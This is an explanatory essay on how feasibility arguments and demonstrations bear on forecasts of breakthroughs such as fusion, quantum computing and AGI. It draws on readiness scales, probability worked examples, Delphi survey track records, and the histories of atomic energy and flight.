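# Feasibility in advance and demonstrated achievement in forecasting technical breakthroughs

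## What does it mean to call a technology feasible before it exists?

Technological forecasting means estimating whether and when a technology will come into use. For a technology that nobody has built, the estimate often starts from a feasibility argument, which is an argument that known science allows somebody to build it. Scientists and engineers have made such arguments for nuclear fusion power stations, large quantum computers, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. A demonstration is a different kind of evidence, in which a working instance shows some stated capability, whether or not it is useful or affordable.

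Much confusion about these forecasts comes from the word "possible". "Fusion power is possible" can mean that no law of physics forbids it, or that engineers could have a plant running by 2040. A person can consistently accept the first claim, which has no date, and reject the second. But because the same word is used for both, people who accept the physics can easily feel that they have also agreed to something about 2040. The physicist Carlton Caves remarked in 2003 that "possible" has to mean "in n years".

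### A ladder of claims

Several claims of increasing strength lie between "physics allows it" and "people buy it", and the table below numbers them. The right-hand column roughly matches them to the nine levels in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, which grade how mature a piece of equipment is.

| Rung | Claim | Nearest readiness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The technology is consistent with the known laws of nature (physical possibility) | 1 |
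| 2 | A design on paper should work | 2, and the analytical half of 3 |
| 3 | Laboratories have shown the critical parts working | 3 to 5 |
| 4 | Somebody has run a prototype of the whole | 6 to 8 |
| 5 | The technology is useful and affordable in routine use | 9 and beyond |

Feasibility arguments belong to rungs 1 and 2. Demonstrations begin at rung 3.

According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version of the technology readiness scale, with seven levels, in 1974. The agency expanded it to nine levels in the 1990s, and industry adopted it. The document uses fuel cells as an example. When someone has learned that hydrogen and oxygen can combine to generate electricity and suggests a machine to do it, the technology is at level 1. The fuel cells that powered the space shuttle were at level 9.

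The requirements become steadily more physical as the levels rise. At level 2, an inventor has named an application, but NASA describes it as speculative, with no experimental proof or detailed analysis to support it. Level 3 requires both analysis and laboratory work. A careful paper design with sound calculations but no experiments therefore falls between levels 2 and 3, as do many of the feasibility arguments that matter for forecasting. At levels 4 and 5, engineers build a rough assembly and test it, first in the laboratory and then under simulated operating conditions. Levels 6 and 7 require a prototype that addresses all the critical problems of scale, level 8 requires tests of the finished product, and level 9 requires a successful mission.

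A successful mission is a long way from routine use, and level 9 has no requirement about price. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which tracks energy technologies for governments, has therefore extended the scale. IEA's *Innovation Gaps* adds a level 10, for commercial products that still need integrating into the wider system, and a level 11, for products whose growth has become predictable. IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) reports that only 20% of the technologies at level 9 in 2020 have since moved up, and that about 115 of the 640 technologies on its list are on sale but hardly in use.

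*Appendix G Technology Assessment/Insertion*, in NASA's engineering handbook, defines a readiness level as a description of performance history, meaning what engineers have shown and under what conditions. The handbook discourages treating a level as a forecast, as if level 6 meant "two thirds of the way there". A separate assessment, the "advancement degree of difficulty", covers how hard the next step will be. Under the handbook's rules, a system rates only as high as its least mature element, so one part at level 2 puts the whole machine at level 2. Equipment that has flown for years also drops back to level 5, at least at first, when a new project puts it in a different design or environment.

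### Feasible if somebody tries

A readiness level records what people have already done, whereas "feasible" describes what they could do. The philosophers who have worked hardest on feasibility were mostly thinking about ethics and politics, where it matters because a person can hardly have a duty to do what she cannot do. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) propose that an action is feasible when the agent would have a reasonable probability of success if he tried. They distinguish this from possibility, because a delicate brain operation is not feasible for someone with no medical knowledge, even though no law of logic or nature stops him from completing it. They also distinguish it from likelihood, because a father could easily get to his daughter's hockey game even if he is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed and miss it.

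This definition carries over to technology fairly well. A machine that no government or company will ever pay for can still be feasible, in the sense that a serious attempt would probably succeed. The definition also shows that a bare claim of feasibility leaves out who is trying, with how much money, and for how long. A reactor might be feasible for a consortium of governments over thirty years but not for a start-up with five years of cash.

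The standard objection to the 2007 definition is that it counts an action as feasible even for people who cannot bring themselves to try it. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, a later survey of the debate, imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and so cannot enter the water to save a drowning person, though the jellyfish there are harmless. The definition makes the rescue feasible because Phelps would succeed if he tried. Many philosophers think this is wrong, though others accept it. In technology, the equivalent might be a legislature that would not fund a project under any realistic circumstances. This is a real difficulty for a theory of duty, but a forecaster can avoid it by separately estimating the chance that somebody makes a serious attempt and the chance that the attempt succeeds, and by never reporting the second as the overall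 chance that the technology is achieved.

Success does not settle whether a technology was feasible either. In *"Actual" does not imply "feasible"*, Southwood and Wiens argue that people sometimes achieve things by a fluke, and that a fluke was not feasible even though it happened. If they are right, someone who called a technology feasible beforehand deserves less credit for a single lucky success than it might seem.

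The philosopher of technology Alfred Nordmann uses the word "feasible" more strictly. *(Im)Plausibility2* lays out his series of terms, which runs from the logically possible to the actually real. A perpetual-motion machine is logically possible, since one can imagine it without contradiction, but physically impossible. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan breaks no law of nature but is technically impossible, because it exceeds the planet's resources and human ability. To be feasible, something technically possible must also fit the existing money, time, law and infrastructure, and must not defeat its own purpose. His example of a failure at this stage is a hydrogen economy in which producing the hydrogen takes more energy than the hydrogen gives back. A fusion plant that consumed more electricity than it generated would fail in the same way.

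In the series, plausibility falls between feasibility and probability. A scenario is plausible if it is feasible and people would not be terribly surprised to see it happen. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, as the past proves, but quite implausible as public transport today. Nordmann singles out the attitude that "what can be done, will be done" because it jumps from physical or technical possibility almost straight to reality. His "feasible" already includes budgets and laws, so it is a much stricter standard than most feasibility arguments are meant to meet. Those arguments usually stop at what he calls technical possibility, and some stop at physical possibility.

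### Three technologies and their finishing lines

A technology arrives when it meets a stated standard. The standard has to be stated because fusion, quantum computing and AGI could each meet different standards years apart.

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually the heavy forms of hydrogen deuterium and tritium, into a heavier one and releases energy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), engineers who want useful power must heat the fuel to about 100 million degrees Celsius, keep the reaction going long enough to release more energy than the total they put in, and convert the output into a usable form such as electricity. Physicists measure progress by the fusion gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A Q above 1 is called scientific breakeven. The National Ignition Facility,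 a US government laser laboratory, passed that point in December 2022, in a burst lasting less than a nanosecond.

The 2022 shot fully demonstrated breakeven, but as evidence about power stations it sits on rung 3 because it showed only one critical part. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) still lists breeding and handling fuel, and materials that can survive inside a reactor, among the gaps to close. Fusion's "arrival" usually means either first power to the grid or a first commercial plant, so two forecasts can give the same date for different events. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory hopes to operate a pilot plant by 2035, purely for testing, while most of the private fusion companies in a 2025 industry survey expected a commercially viable plant by the same year, as the Congressional Research Service reports. The laboratory's target is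 on rung 4 and the companies' is on rung 5.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, unlike ordinary bits, which hold one or the other. It can therefore solve certain problems, such as factoring very large numbers, in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Qubits are prone to errors, so a large machine has to correct them as it runs. That works only if the physical error rate is below the error-correction threshold, the rate under which adding qubits makes the computation more reliable.

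The clearest standard for arrival comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is meant to determine whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer, one whose computational value exceeds its cost, by 2033. Companies first describe a concept, then write a development plan that covers the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them. In the final stage they work with the government to verify that the machine could be constructed as designed and would operate as intended. Six companies were in that stage in October 2026, each eligible for up to $300 million. Because no utility-scale computer exists yet, most of this work is a check on the argument that one is feasible.

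AGI has no comparable standard. "Virtually any cognitive task" leaves open which tasks count, whose performance is the yardstick, and whether one system must do everything or a collection of specialised ones will do. Some forecasts are about what an AI can do in a test, and others are about the work AI has taken over in the economy. An AI can also be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others for years, so people may never agree on the day AGI arrived. Two forecasters who give dates ten years apart may therefore be forecasting different events.

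### The vocabulary of forecasts

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over arrival dates instead of naming one date. For a hypothetical technology, she might put 10% on arrival before 2030, 25% on the 2030s, 25% on the 2040s, 20% on some later time and 20% on never. The median date is the point by which the running total reaches 50%. The total is 35% at the start of 2040 and 60% at the start of 2050, so the median falls in the 2040s, at about the start of 2046 if the probability is spread evenly over the decade. An average date would be meaningless here because "never" has no year. If she raised "never" above 50%, there would be no median date either.

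DARPA thinks it more likely than not that some company will build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. This puts the agency's median at 2033 or earlier, but the forecast does not specify the rest of the distribution. A 55% chance by 2033 would fit the forecast whether the chance rose to 95% by 2036 or only to 60% by 2060.

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence under discussion. Track records are a good source of priors. According to the IEA, around 40% of almost 400 energy designs and components that had not reached the market have moved up at least one step in maturity since 2020, and just 3% of the technologies it tracks climbed two steps in five years. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a new energy design might therefore start with a prior of 40% for at least one step in the next five years and 3% for two.

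The hazard rate is the chance that a technology arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose it is a constant 10%. The chance that the technology has not arrived after five years is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the chance of arrival within five years is 41%. The cumulative chance passes 50% in the seventh year. (The 40% prior in the last paragraph corresponds to a hazard rate of roughly 10% a year for a single step.) Hazard rates can also change over time. If the rate is 1% a year for a decade, while nobody has a prototype, and 20% a year after that, the median arrival time falls in the thirteenth year, even though arrival was very unlikely in each of the first ten.

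A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US National Academies concluded in 2021 that running a fusion pilot plant between 2035 and 2040 would require "urgent investments" by government and industry. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a working pilot plant by 2040 is 50% with the investment and 5% without it, and that the investment has a 30% chance of being made. The unconditional forecast is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 18.5%. The 50% is a feasibility estimate in Brennan and Southwood's sense, the chance of success given a real attempt. Reporting it as the overall chance of a plant by 2040 would overstate the forecast by a factor of nearly three.

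## How much does possibility alone say about the date?

Feasibility affects a forecast much as the investment did in the pilot-plant example, except that the chance of success without it is zero, since nobody can build something that cannot work. This leaves

P(arrives by t) = P(feasible) × P(arrives by t, given feasible)

Here t is a date, and "feasible" means that at least one way of building the technology would work. The formula requires a definition like this, under which a technology can't arrive unless it is feasible. In Brennan and Southwood's sense, a technology might arrive by a fluke without having been feasible, so the formula would give slightly too low a number.

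### The most a feasibility argument can add

Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology has a 25% chance of arriving within 20 years if it is feasible. She is 80% sure that it is feasible, so her forecast is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. If somebody then publishes an argument that removes all doubt about feasibility but adds no other information, her forecast rises to 25%. A colleague who agrees with the 25% but thinks the technology is only 5% likely to be feasible starts at 1.25%. The same argument raises his forecast to 25% too, a twentyfold increase.

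| Confidence in feasibility beforehand | 20-year forecast before the argument | Forecast after it | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23.75% | 25% | 1.05 |
| 80% | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 2 |
| 20% | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| 5% | 1.25% | 25% | 20 |

Evidence of feasibility can multiply the forecast by at most 1/P(feasible), and few arguments achieve this because few remove all doubt. By Bayes' rule, an argument triples the odds of feasibility if it is three times as likely to look sound when the technology is feasible as when it is not. Such an argument would raise the first forecaster's probability of feasibility from 80% to 92%, and her probability of arrival from 20% to 23%. Her colleague's probability of feasibility would rise from 5% to 14%, and his probability of arrival from 1.25% to 3.4%, far below the 25% he would give if he were certain of feasibility.

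Feasibility arguments are most informative when many people doubted that the breakthrough was possible. If well-informed people already accepted the physics and were worried about the money or the schedule, a better argument about the physics should hardly change their forecasts.

The factor is also the same for every date. Suppose a feasible breakthrough has a 25% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. A forecaster who is 80% confident in feasibility puts the chances at 20% and 40%. Once she is certain, she puts them at 25% and 50%. Her median date moves up to year 40 from some later year, but only because "never" has become less likely. She still considers arrival in the first 20 years exactly as likely as arrival in the second 20, so learning only that the breakthrough is possible hasn't helped her judge which decade to expect it in.

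A bigger jump requires an argument that the technology is also easy. A paper might describe a design that uses only parts already on sale, and so raise the 25% to 50%. The forecaster who began at 20% would then go to 50%, a 2.5-fold increase and well past her ceiling of 1.25. A paper can also lower her forecast. If the only design anyone can find requires a machine the size of a city, the 25% might fall to 10%, and her forecast would halve even though she had become certain that the technology was feasible. This is a hazard with feasibility arguments, since an author who only wants to show that something can be done has little reason to look for a cheap way to do it.

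Evidence against feasibility is not limited in the same way, since a sound proof that a technology cannot work reduces any forecast to zero. Years of failed attempts can lower both the chance that the technology is feasible and the chance that it will arrive if it is. The physicist Daniel Lidar's argument that no law of nature forbids large quantum computers counters claims that they are impossible, but by itself it does not change the chance that they will arrive if they are feasible.

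### Steps and routes

The 25% in these examples was made up. A common way to estimate the number for a real technology is to list the steps between today and a working machine. If five steps are all necessary, and each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones are complete, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The chance of each step should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are complete. A team that manages the hardest step is probably capable and understands the problem well, so its chances on the rest may be better than they looked at the outset. If the first of five steps has an 80% chance and each later step then has a 95% chance, the chance of completing all five is 65%. A forecaster who multiplies the chances each step appears to have today will usually get a total that is too low.

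Most goals can also be reached in more than one way. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.67³, or 30%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. A critic who studied only one route could assess it correctly and still underestimate the chance of reaching the goal by more than half.

In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that pessimists routinely treat the present design as the only possible one, find a part that will probably fail, and conclude that the goal is out of reach. A critic of the Wright brothers would have been correct that their methods could never lead to bird flight, but people fly by balloon, propeller, jet and rocket, none of which needs a bird's wing. Branwen's other examples include the Manhattan Project, which pursued several ways of making bomb material in parallel, and vacuum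 tubes, which stopped shrinking while computers kept improving. Branwen also criticizes arguments that multiply many small probabilities. A critic of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) might multiply a series of 10% chances and get roughly zero, but several of the steps are unnecessary. For instance, a cryonics company could go bankrupt without anybody thawing the bodies.

This is good advice, but the examples make it look better than it is. The Manhattan and Apollo projects could pay for several routes at once because, as Branwen notes, money was no object. A route that nobody funds adds nothing to the forecast, and routes that people try one after another take longer. Having many routes is therefore a much better reason to expect a technology eventually than to expect it soon. For example, if each attempt lasts 15 years and has a 33% chance of success, three simultaneous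 attempts give a 70% chance of at least one success by year 15. Three successive attempts give 33% by year 15, 55% by year 30 and 70% only by year 45.

Routes can also share a bottleneck. Branwen accepts this exception and calls such goals "quasi-conjunctive", meaning that they behave almost as if there were one chain of necessary steps. Branwen's example is iterated embryo selection, which would breed many generations of human cells in a laboratory. This requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and Branwen thinks there is probably only one effective way to do that. Genome synthesis, which means writing the desired DNA from scratch, can use any of several chemical methods, so Branwen bets that it will come first, despite embryo selection's head start.

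Having several routes to a breakthrough helps less if they share the same hard step. Suppose each of three routes has four steps of its own, each with an 80% chance of success, and one hard step with a 30% chance. Each route then has a 12% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 33% if the hard step is a different problem on each route, but 24% if it is the same problem on all three. With ten routes, the chance is 73% if the hard steps are separate and just under 30% if they are shared. Adding more routes that share the hard step can never raise the chance above 30%. A forecaster should therefore check whether the proposals all depend on the same unsolved problem before counting them.

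### From "if" to "then"

A forecast can also go wrong because people forget the condition it depends on. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accuses writers on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement of this. They start with a technology that might be possible and go on to a consequence that demands immediate attention, and by the end of the sentence the technology seems inevitable. In his words, "an imagined future overwhelms the present." In his clearest example, people who could conquer ageing would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

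In terms of the formula, the mistake is to work out what would follow if both factors were 1 and then forget that they are not. Trend lines make this mistake easier. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words using brain signals. The devices managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and according to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. Nordmann complains that nobody at this point examined that condition. He contrasts this with global warming, where people who heard "if current trends continue" checked whether the trends were real and whether anyone could stop them. That seems the right approach for forecasters too, because evidence about such a condition is nearly always available now.

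Nordmann's attack on the philosopher Nick Bostrom is less convincing. Bostrom had written that assuming artificial intelligence (AI) to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as an inference from "we can't be sure" to "the chances are equal". But Bostrom concluded only the much weaker claim that the possibility deserved consideration, and AI has since advanced so far that human-level machines by 2050 no longer seem remote. Still, Nordmann has a point that ignorance about a date does not produce a probability, since someone could have written the same sentence about any technology that nobody had ruled out.

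A good answer to his complaint that speculation wastes scarce ethical attention is that the stakes matter as well as the odds. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss of 10, twice that of a 50% chance of losing 10. Ethicists who considered only likely or current problems would ignore the first risk, and they could give scientists little advice until their inventions had already arrived. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) discusses a recent version of this reasoning under the name "the nontrivial probability gambit", according to which a 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, even if a highly credible model implies that they are low.

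This answer is about what people should prepare for and doesn't change the forecast. It also relies on a probability, 1%, that doesn't follow from possibility alone. A physically possible technology could have a 1% chance of arriving this century or a one-in-a-billion chance, and the case for preparing would be very different. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts extreme imaginary cases in moral theory if someone justifies applying the theory to them, but finds unrealistic scenarios harder to defend in applied ethics, where they can draw attention away from more urgent problems.

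Sometimes no one can supply a number. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, discusses this situation and calls an argument that draws its conclusion from what merely could happen a "mere possibility argument". He does not think such arguments are always bad. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head for fun, "it can be loaded" is an excellent reason to stop, even though there is no reason to think that it is. But people can produce arguments of this form without limit. For example, almost any action or failure to act could lead to a conflict that ends in war.

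Hansson proposes two tests of whether an argument based on mere possibility is useful. The test of alternative effects is whether the same technology could just as plausibly have the opposite result. Insect-sized flying robots might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. The test of alternative causes is whether the result is just as plausible without the technology. Supporters of nanotechnology have said it could provide cheap desalination, but so could biotechnology or something else. Hansson concludes that without a credible outline of a solution, the prospect of cheap desalination is no argument for nanotechnology in particular.

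He designed the tests for decisions, but they also work on forecasts. The claim "it could arrive by 2040" fails the first test if the evidence fits "it could still be missing in 2040" equally well. The desalination case is another example of the problem of routes, because we may have strong reason to expect that somebody will meet a need but little reason to expect that any particular machine will do it.

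### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom has also conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. Funding decisions may change the order in which the capabilities arrive, but a neglected capability gets easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a small effort is enough.

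The conjecture is not a tautology, because some capability might be consistent with physics yet too difficult to reach with any amount of continued work. If the conjecture is true, the chance that a feasible technology has arrived by time t approaches 100% as t goes to infinity, but the conjecture does not constrain that chance at any finite t. Technologies with constant hazard rates of 1% and 0.01% a year both satisfy it, though their median arrival times are 69 years and about 6,900 years. Estimating a date therefore requires a hazard rate, which has to come from other evidence.

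The condition about continued effort also matters more for slow technologies. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that research stops for good, the technology with the 1% hazard rate has about a 91% chance of arriving before that happens, while the one with the 0.01% rate has only a 9% chance. The conjecture covers capabilities rather than particular machines, so a world with abundant clean electricity from another source would have the capability that fusion is supposed to provide, even if nobody ever ran a fusion plant.

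### How lists of expected technologies fared

Forecasters have to estimate the hazard rate from experience, and some of the best evidence is in old lists of technologies that experts expected. Japan has surveyed its experts about every five years since 1971, asking when they expect particular developments to happen over roughly the next 30 years. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth had 1,149. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which the same experts answer a questionnaire at least twice and see a summary of everyone's earlier answers before each new round, so their opinions tend to converge.

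Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that expert panels later judged around 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to have come true at least in part. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, found about the same share in its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), which covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys.

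The 70% depends heavily on counting topics that were realised only in part. The panels considered space tourism around the Earth, AI that mimics the thought processes of the brain, and a human effort to balance the planet's heat budget to be partly realised by the end of 2009. The same institute's earlier *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates full from partial success, with each survey checked a little under 20 years after publication.

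| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

For a forecast that states what counts as completion, the relevant column is full realisation, which ranges from 10% to 28%. The invented figure of 25% within 20 years is near the top of that range. The comparison is a little harsh on the experts, since they expected some of the topics to be realised after the date of the check. The decline down the column also does not show that forecasting got worse. The institute points out that later surveys had more topics about widespread use, which made up 19% of the first list and 27% of the fifth. Widespread use depends on society as well as engineering,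 and panels often judged such topics partly realised.

With more time, partial successes tend to become full ones, but the remaining 30% or so of topics stay unrealized. Yokoo suggests that these either need longer than a few decades or have become obsolete. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall, though cost was also a major obstacle in energy, transport and space. Around 30% of the failed topics from the fourth and fifth surveys lost out to an alternative technology. For example, the experts in the fifth survey expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to cover almost every country by 2004. A worldwide data network did arrive, but it used a different technology. Solar cells had a similar problem. The topic in the fourth and fifth surveys was large amorphous silicon cells that convert more than 20% of sunlight, which did not arrive.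 The topic in the ninth survey was cheap, large thin-film cells of at least 20% efficiency, with no material specified.

Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare expected years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when something happened, so there is no average delay to report. Individual topics show how far an expected date can slip. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. By 1992 they expected it in 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel, so over 15 years the expected date had moved 14 or 18 years later. The ninth survey, published in 2010, put the development of a suitable drug at 2023 and its general clinical use at 2032.

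Other forecasts gave dates that were too late. Shortly before scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, experts had predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. In the life-science section of the fifth survey, experts expected 46 topics to be realised after 2010, but panels judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics were realised early. A forecaster might reasonably expect longer delays for a power station than for a laboratory technique, even if the arguments that each is feasible are equally good.

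The lists also depend on what experts are thinking about at the time. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched the Delphi surveys for topics that mention AI. They found 13 in 1987, 14 in 1992, then fewer in each survey until 2010, when there were none. That was around the start of what they call the third AI boom. The 2025 survey has 44. A keyword search misses topics with different wording, but a low point in expert interest was evidently a poor guide to how soon progress would come.

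The experts in the Japanese surveys were not asked to bet on each topic, so the surveys are weak evidence about overconfidence. Better evidence comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% were judged accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts.

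It is not entirely clear how likely Kahn and Wiener thought the 100 items were, and Muehlhauser considers a reading on which they gave each only a 65 to 90% chance. He prefers the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or roughly 17% to 83%. The 100 items they thought more likely should then all have been above 83%. Many of the items were vague, though, and nobody asked other experts in 1967 for comparable forecasts, so it is hard to tell how well an ordinary well-informed person would have done.

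The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The four worst-rated were two forecasts of human hibernation, one of inexpensive missile defence, and one of the use of nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining and excavation. Physicists in 1967 did not doubt that nuclear explosives could excavate on a large scale, so a feasibility argument would have added almost nothing to that last forecast.

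## When has an argument on paper been enough?

Some individual arguments have done far better than these lists. In 1940 two physicists worked out in a few pages that a uranium bomb was feasible, and the United States had one five years later. Other calculations that looked just as careful turned out to be wrong or led to no working technology for decades. Nuclear fission, powered flight and molecular manufacturing are good cases for studying why some arguments succeed and others fail, because in each case someone published a detailed argument for or against the technology before anyone had built it.

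### Atomic energy, 1933 to 1945

People promised atomic power long before physicists knew how to produce it. In 1921 the physicist O. W. Richardson told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the atom would supply limitless power if its energy "could be intensified and controlled", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom* (1921). New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts that after Ernest Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory split the atom, a British newspaper announced that mankind's electrical power might grow 160-fold.

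On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of these atoms was "talking moonshine", according to a Times report that Today in Science History reproduces. This was a fair judgement of the reactions then known, though people often cite it as a famous expert's blunder. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the journal Nature's account of the meeting, describes several, including one in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium with energies of up to 0.7 million electronvolts. A lithium nucleus that captured a proton split into two alpha particles and released about 17 million electronvolts, roughly 25 times the proton's energy. To break even, about one proton in 25 would have had to split a nucleus, but nearly all of them lost their energy to electrons in the target. The alpha particles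 did not split more lithium in any useful number, so each new reaction needed another proton from the accelerator.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and soon thought of a way around this. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so they pass electrons easily and nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would supply its own projectiles. Let k be the average number of new reactions that each reaction sets off. If k is 0.9, a chain started by one reaction averages 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, reactions in total before it dies out. If k is 2, the 80th generation alone contains 2⁸⁰ reactions, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

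Szilard patented the neutron chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain one. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that there was no longer much point in maintaining it. His reasoning was sound, but it depended on a material that might not exist. A forecaster in 1934 could have accepted every step without knowing whether anyone could achieve a self-sustaining reaction.

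In Berlin that same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing experiments in which uranium struck by neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over the Christmas holidays that the nucleus had split, and Frisch soon confirmed it by experiment (Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). By April 1939, teams in Paris and New York had found that each fission releases more than one neutron. The modern figure is about 2.5, so k exceeds 1 if more than 40% of the neutrons cause another fission.

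Szilard's argument became informative in 1939 because physicists had now measured the number it depended on, though his reasoning had not changed. The missing ingredient was uranium, which companies already mined, so the discovery made the technology more likely to arrive early as well as more likely to be feasible.

Later in 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German physicist at the University of Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of a fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction, but he did not put numbers into it. Around February 1940 Frisch, who was also in Birmingham by then, asked him what would happen with a large sample of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily. They estimated a critical mass of about 600 grams and wrote a memorandum for the British government. Reed gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, roughly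 77 times their estimate.

Most of the error came from the cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Nobody had measured it for fast neutrons in uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls assumed 10 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls this figure a conjecture and finds it far too high, though not unreasonable for the time.

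The Frisch–Peierls memorandum underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235 by a factor of 77, but its conclusion that a bomb was feasible still held because it had so much room for error. A sphere's mass grows with the cube of its radius, so the true critical sphere, about 17 centimetres across, is only about four times as wide as the estimate implied. Even if the critical mass had been 600 kilograms, a thousand times the estimate, a large bomber could have lifted it.

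The schedule had no such margin. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and nobody had isolated a gram of it when Frisch and Peierls wrote. Extracting their estimated 600 grams would take at least 84 kilograms of natural uranium, and extracting the actual 46 kilograms would take at least 6.5 tonnes. The United States built enormous separation plants, and the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly everything those plants had produced. If the critical mass had been ten times larger, a uranium bomb would still have been feasible, but the Americans would not have had one in 1945. The underestimate may have brought the date forward, since 600 grams probably sounded more urgent to officials than 46 kilograms would have. A government committee took up the memorandum, and the committee's 1941 report significantly influenced the American programme.

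The calculation for the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, left less room for error. In a stack of graphite and natural uranium, k (the average number of further fissions each fission causes) could exceed 1 by only a few per cent. Fermi therefore built a series of stacks too small to sustain a reaction, measured how the number of neutrons fell with distance inside them, and calculated k for a very large stack of the same design. The first result, in 1941, was 0.87. By the summer of 1942, with purer materials, it was just above 1, so the team had good reason to expect success before it assembled the full reactor. The designers of the Hiroshima bomb were confident enough to skip a full test, but by then they had measured the constants that Frisch and Peierls had guessed.

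### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, argued against flying machines in McClure's Magazine in September 1901 and again in The Independent on 22 October 1903 (date from Today in Science History). The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. Newcomb reprinted the second essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). In it he wrote that the impossibility of a practicable flying machine made from known substances, machinery and forces seemed to him as completely demonstrated as any physical fact could be.

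Newcomb's main argument concerned scale. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. The smallest machine should therefore succeed first. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb predicted that the first successful machine would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He argued that a machine that carried a man would need "some new metal or some new force".

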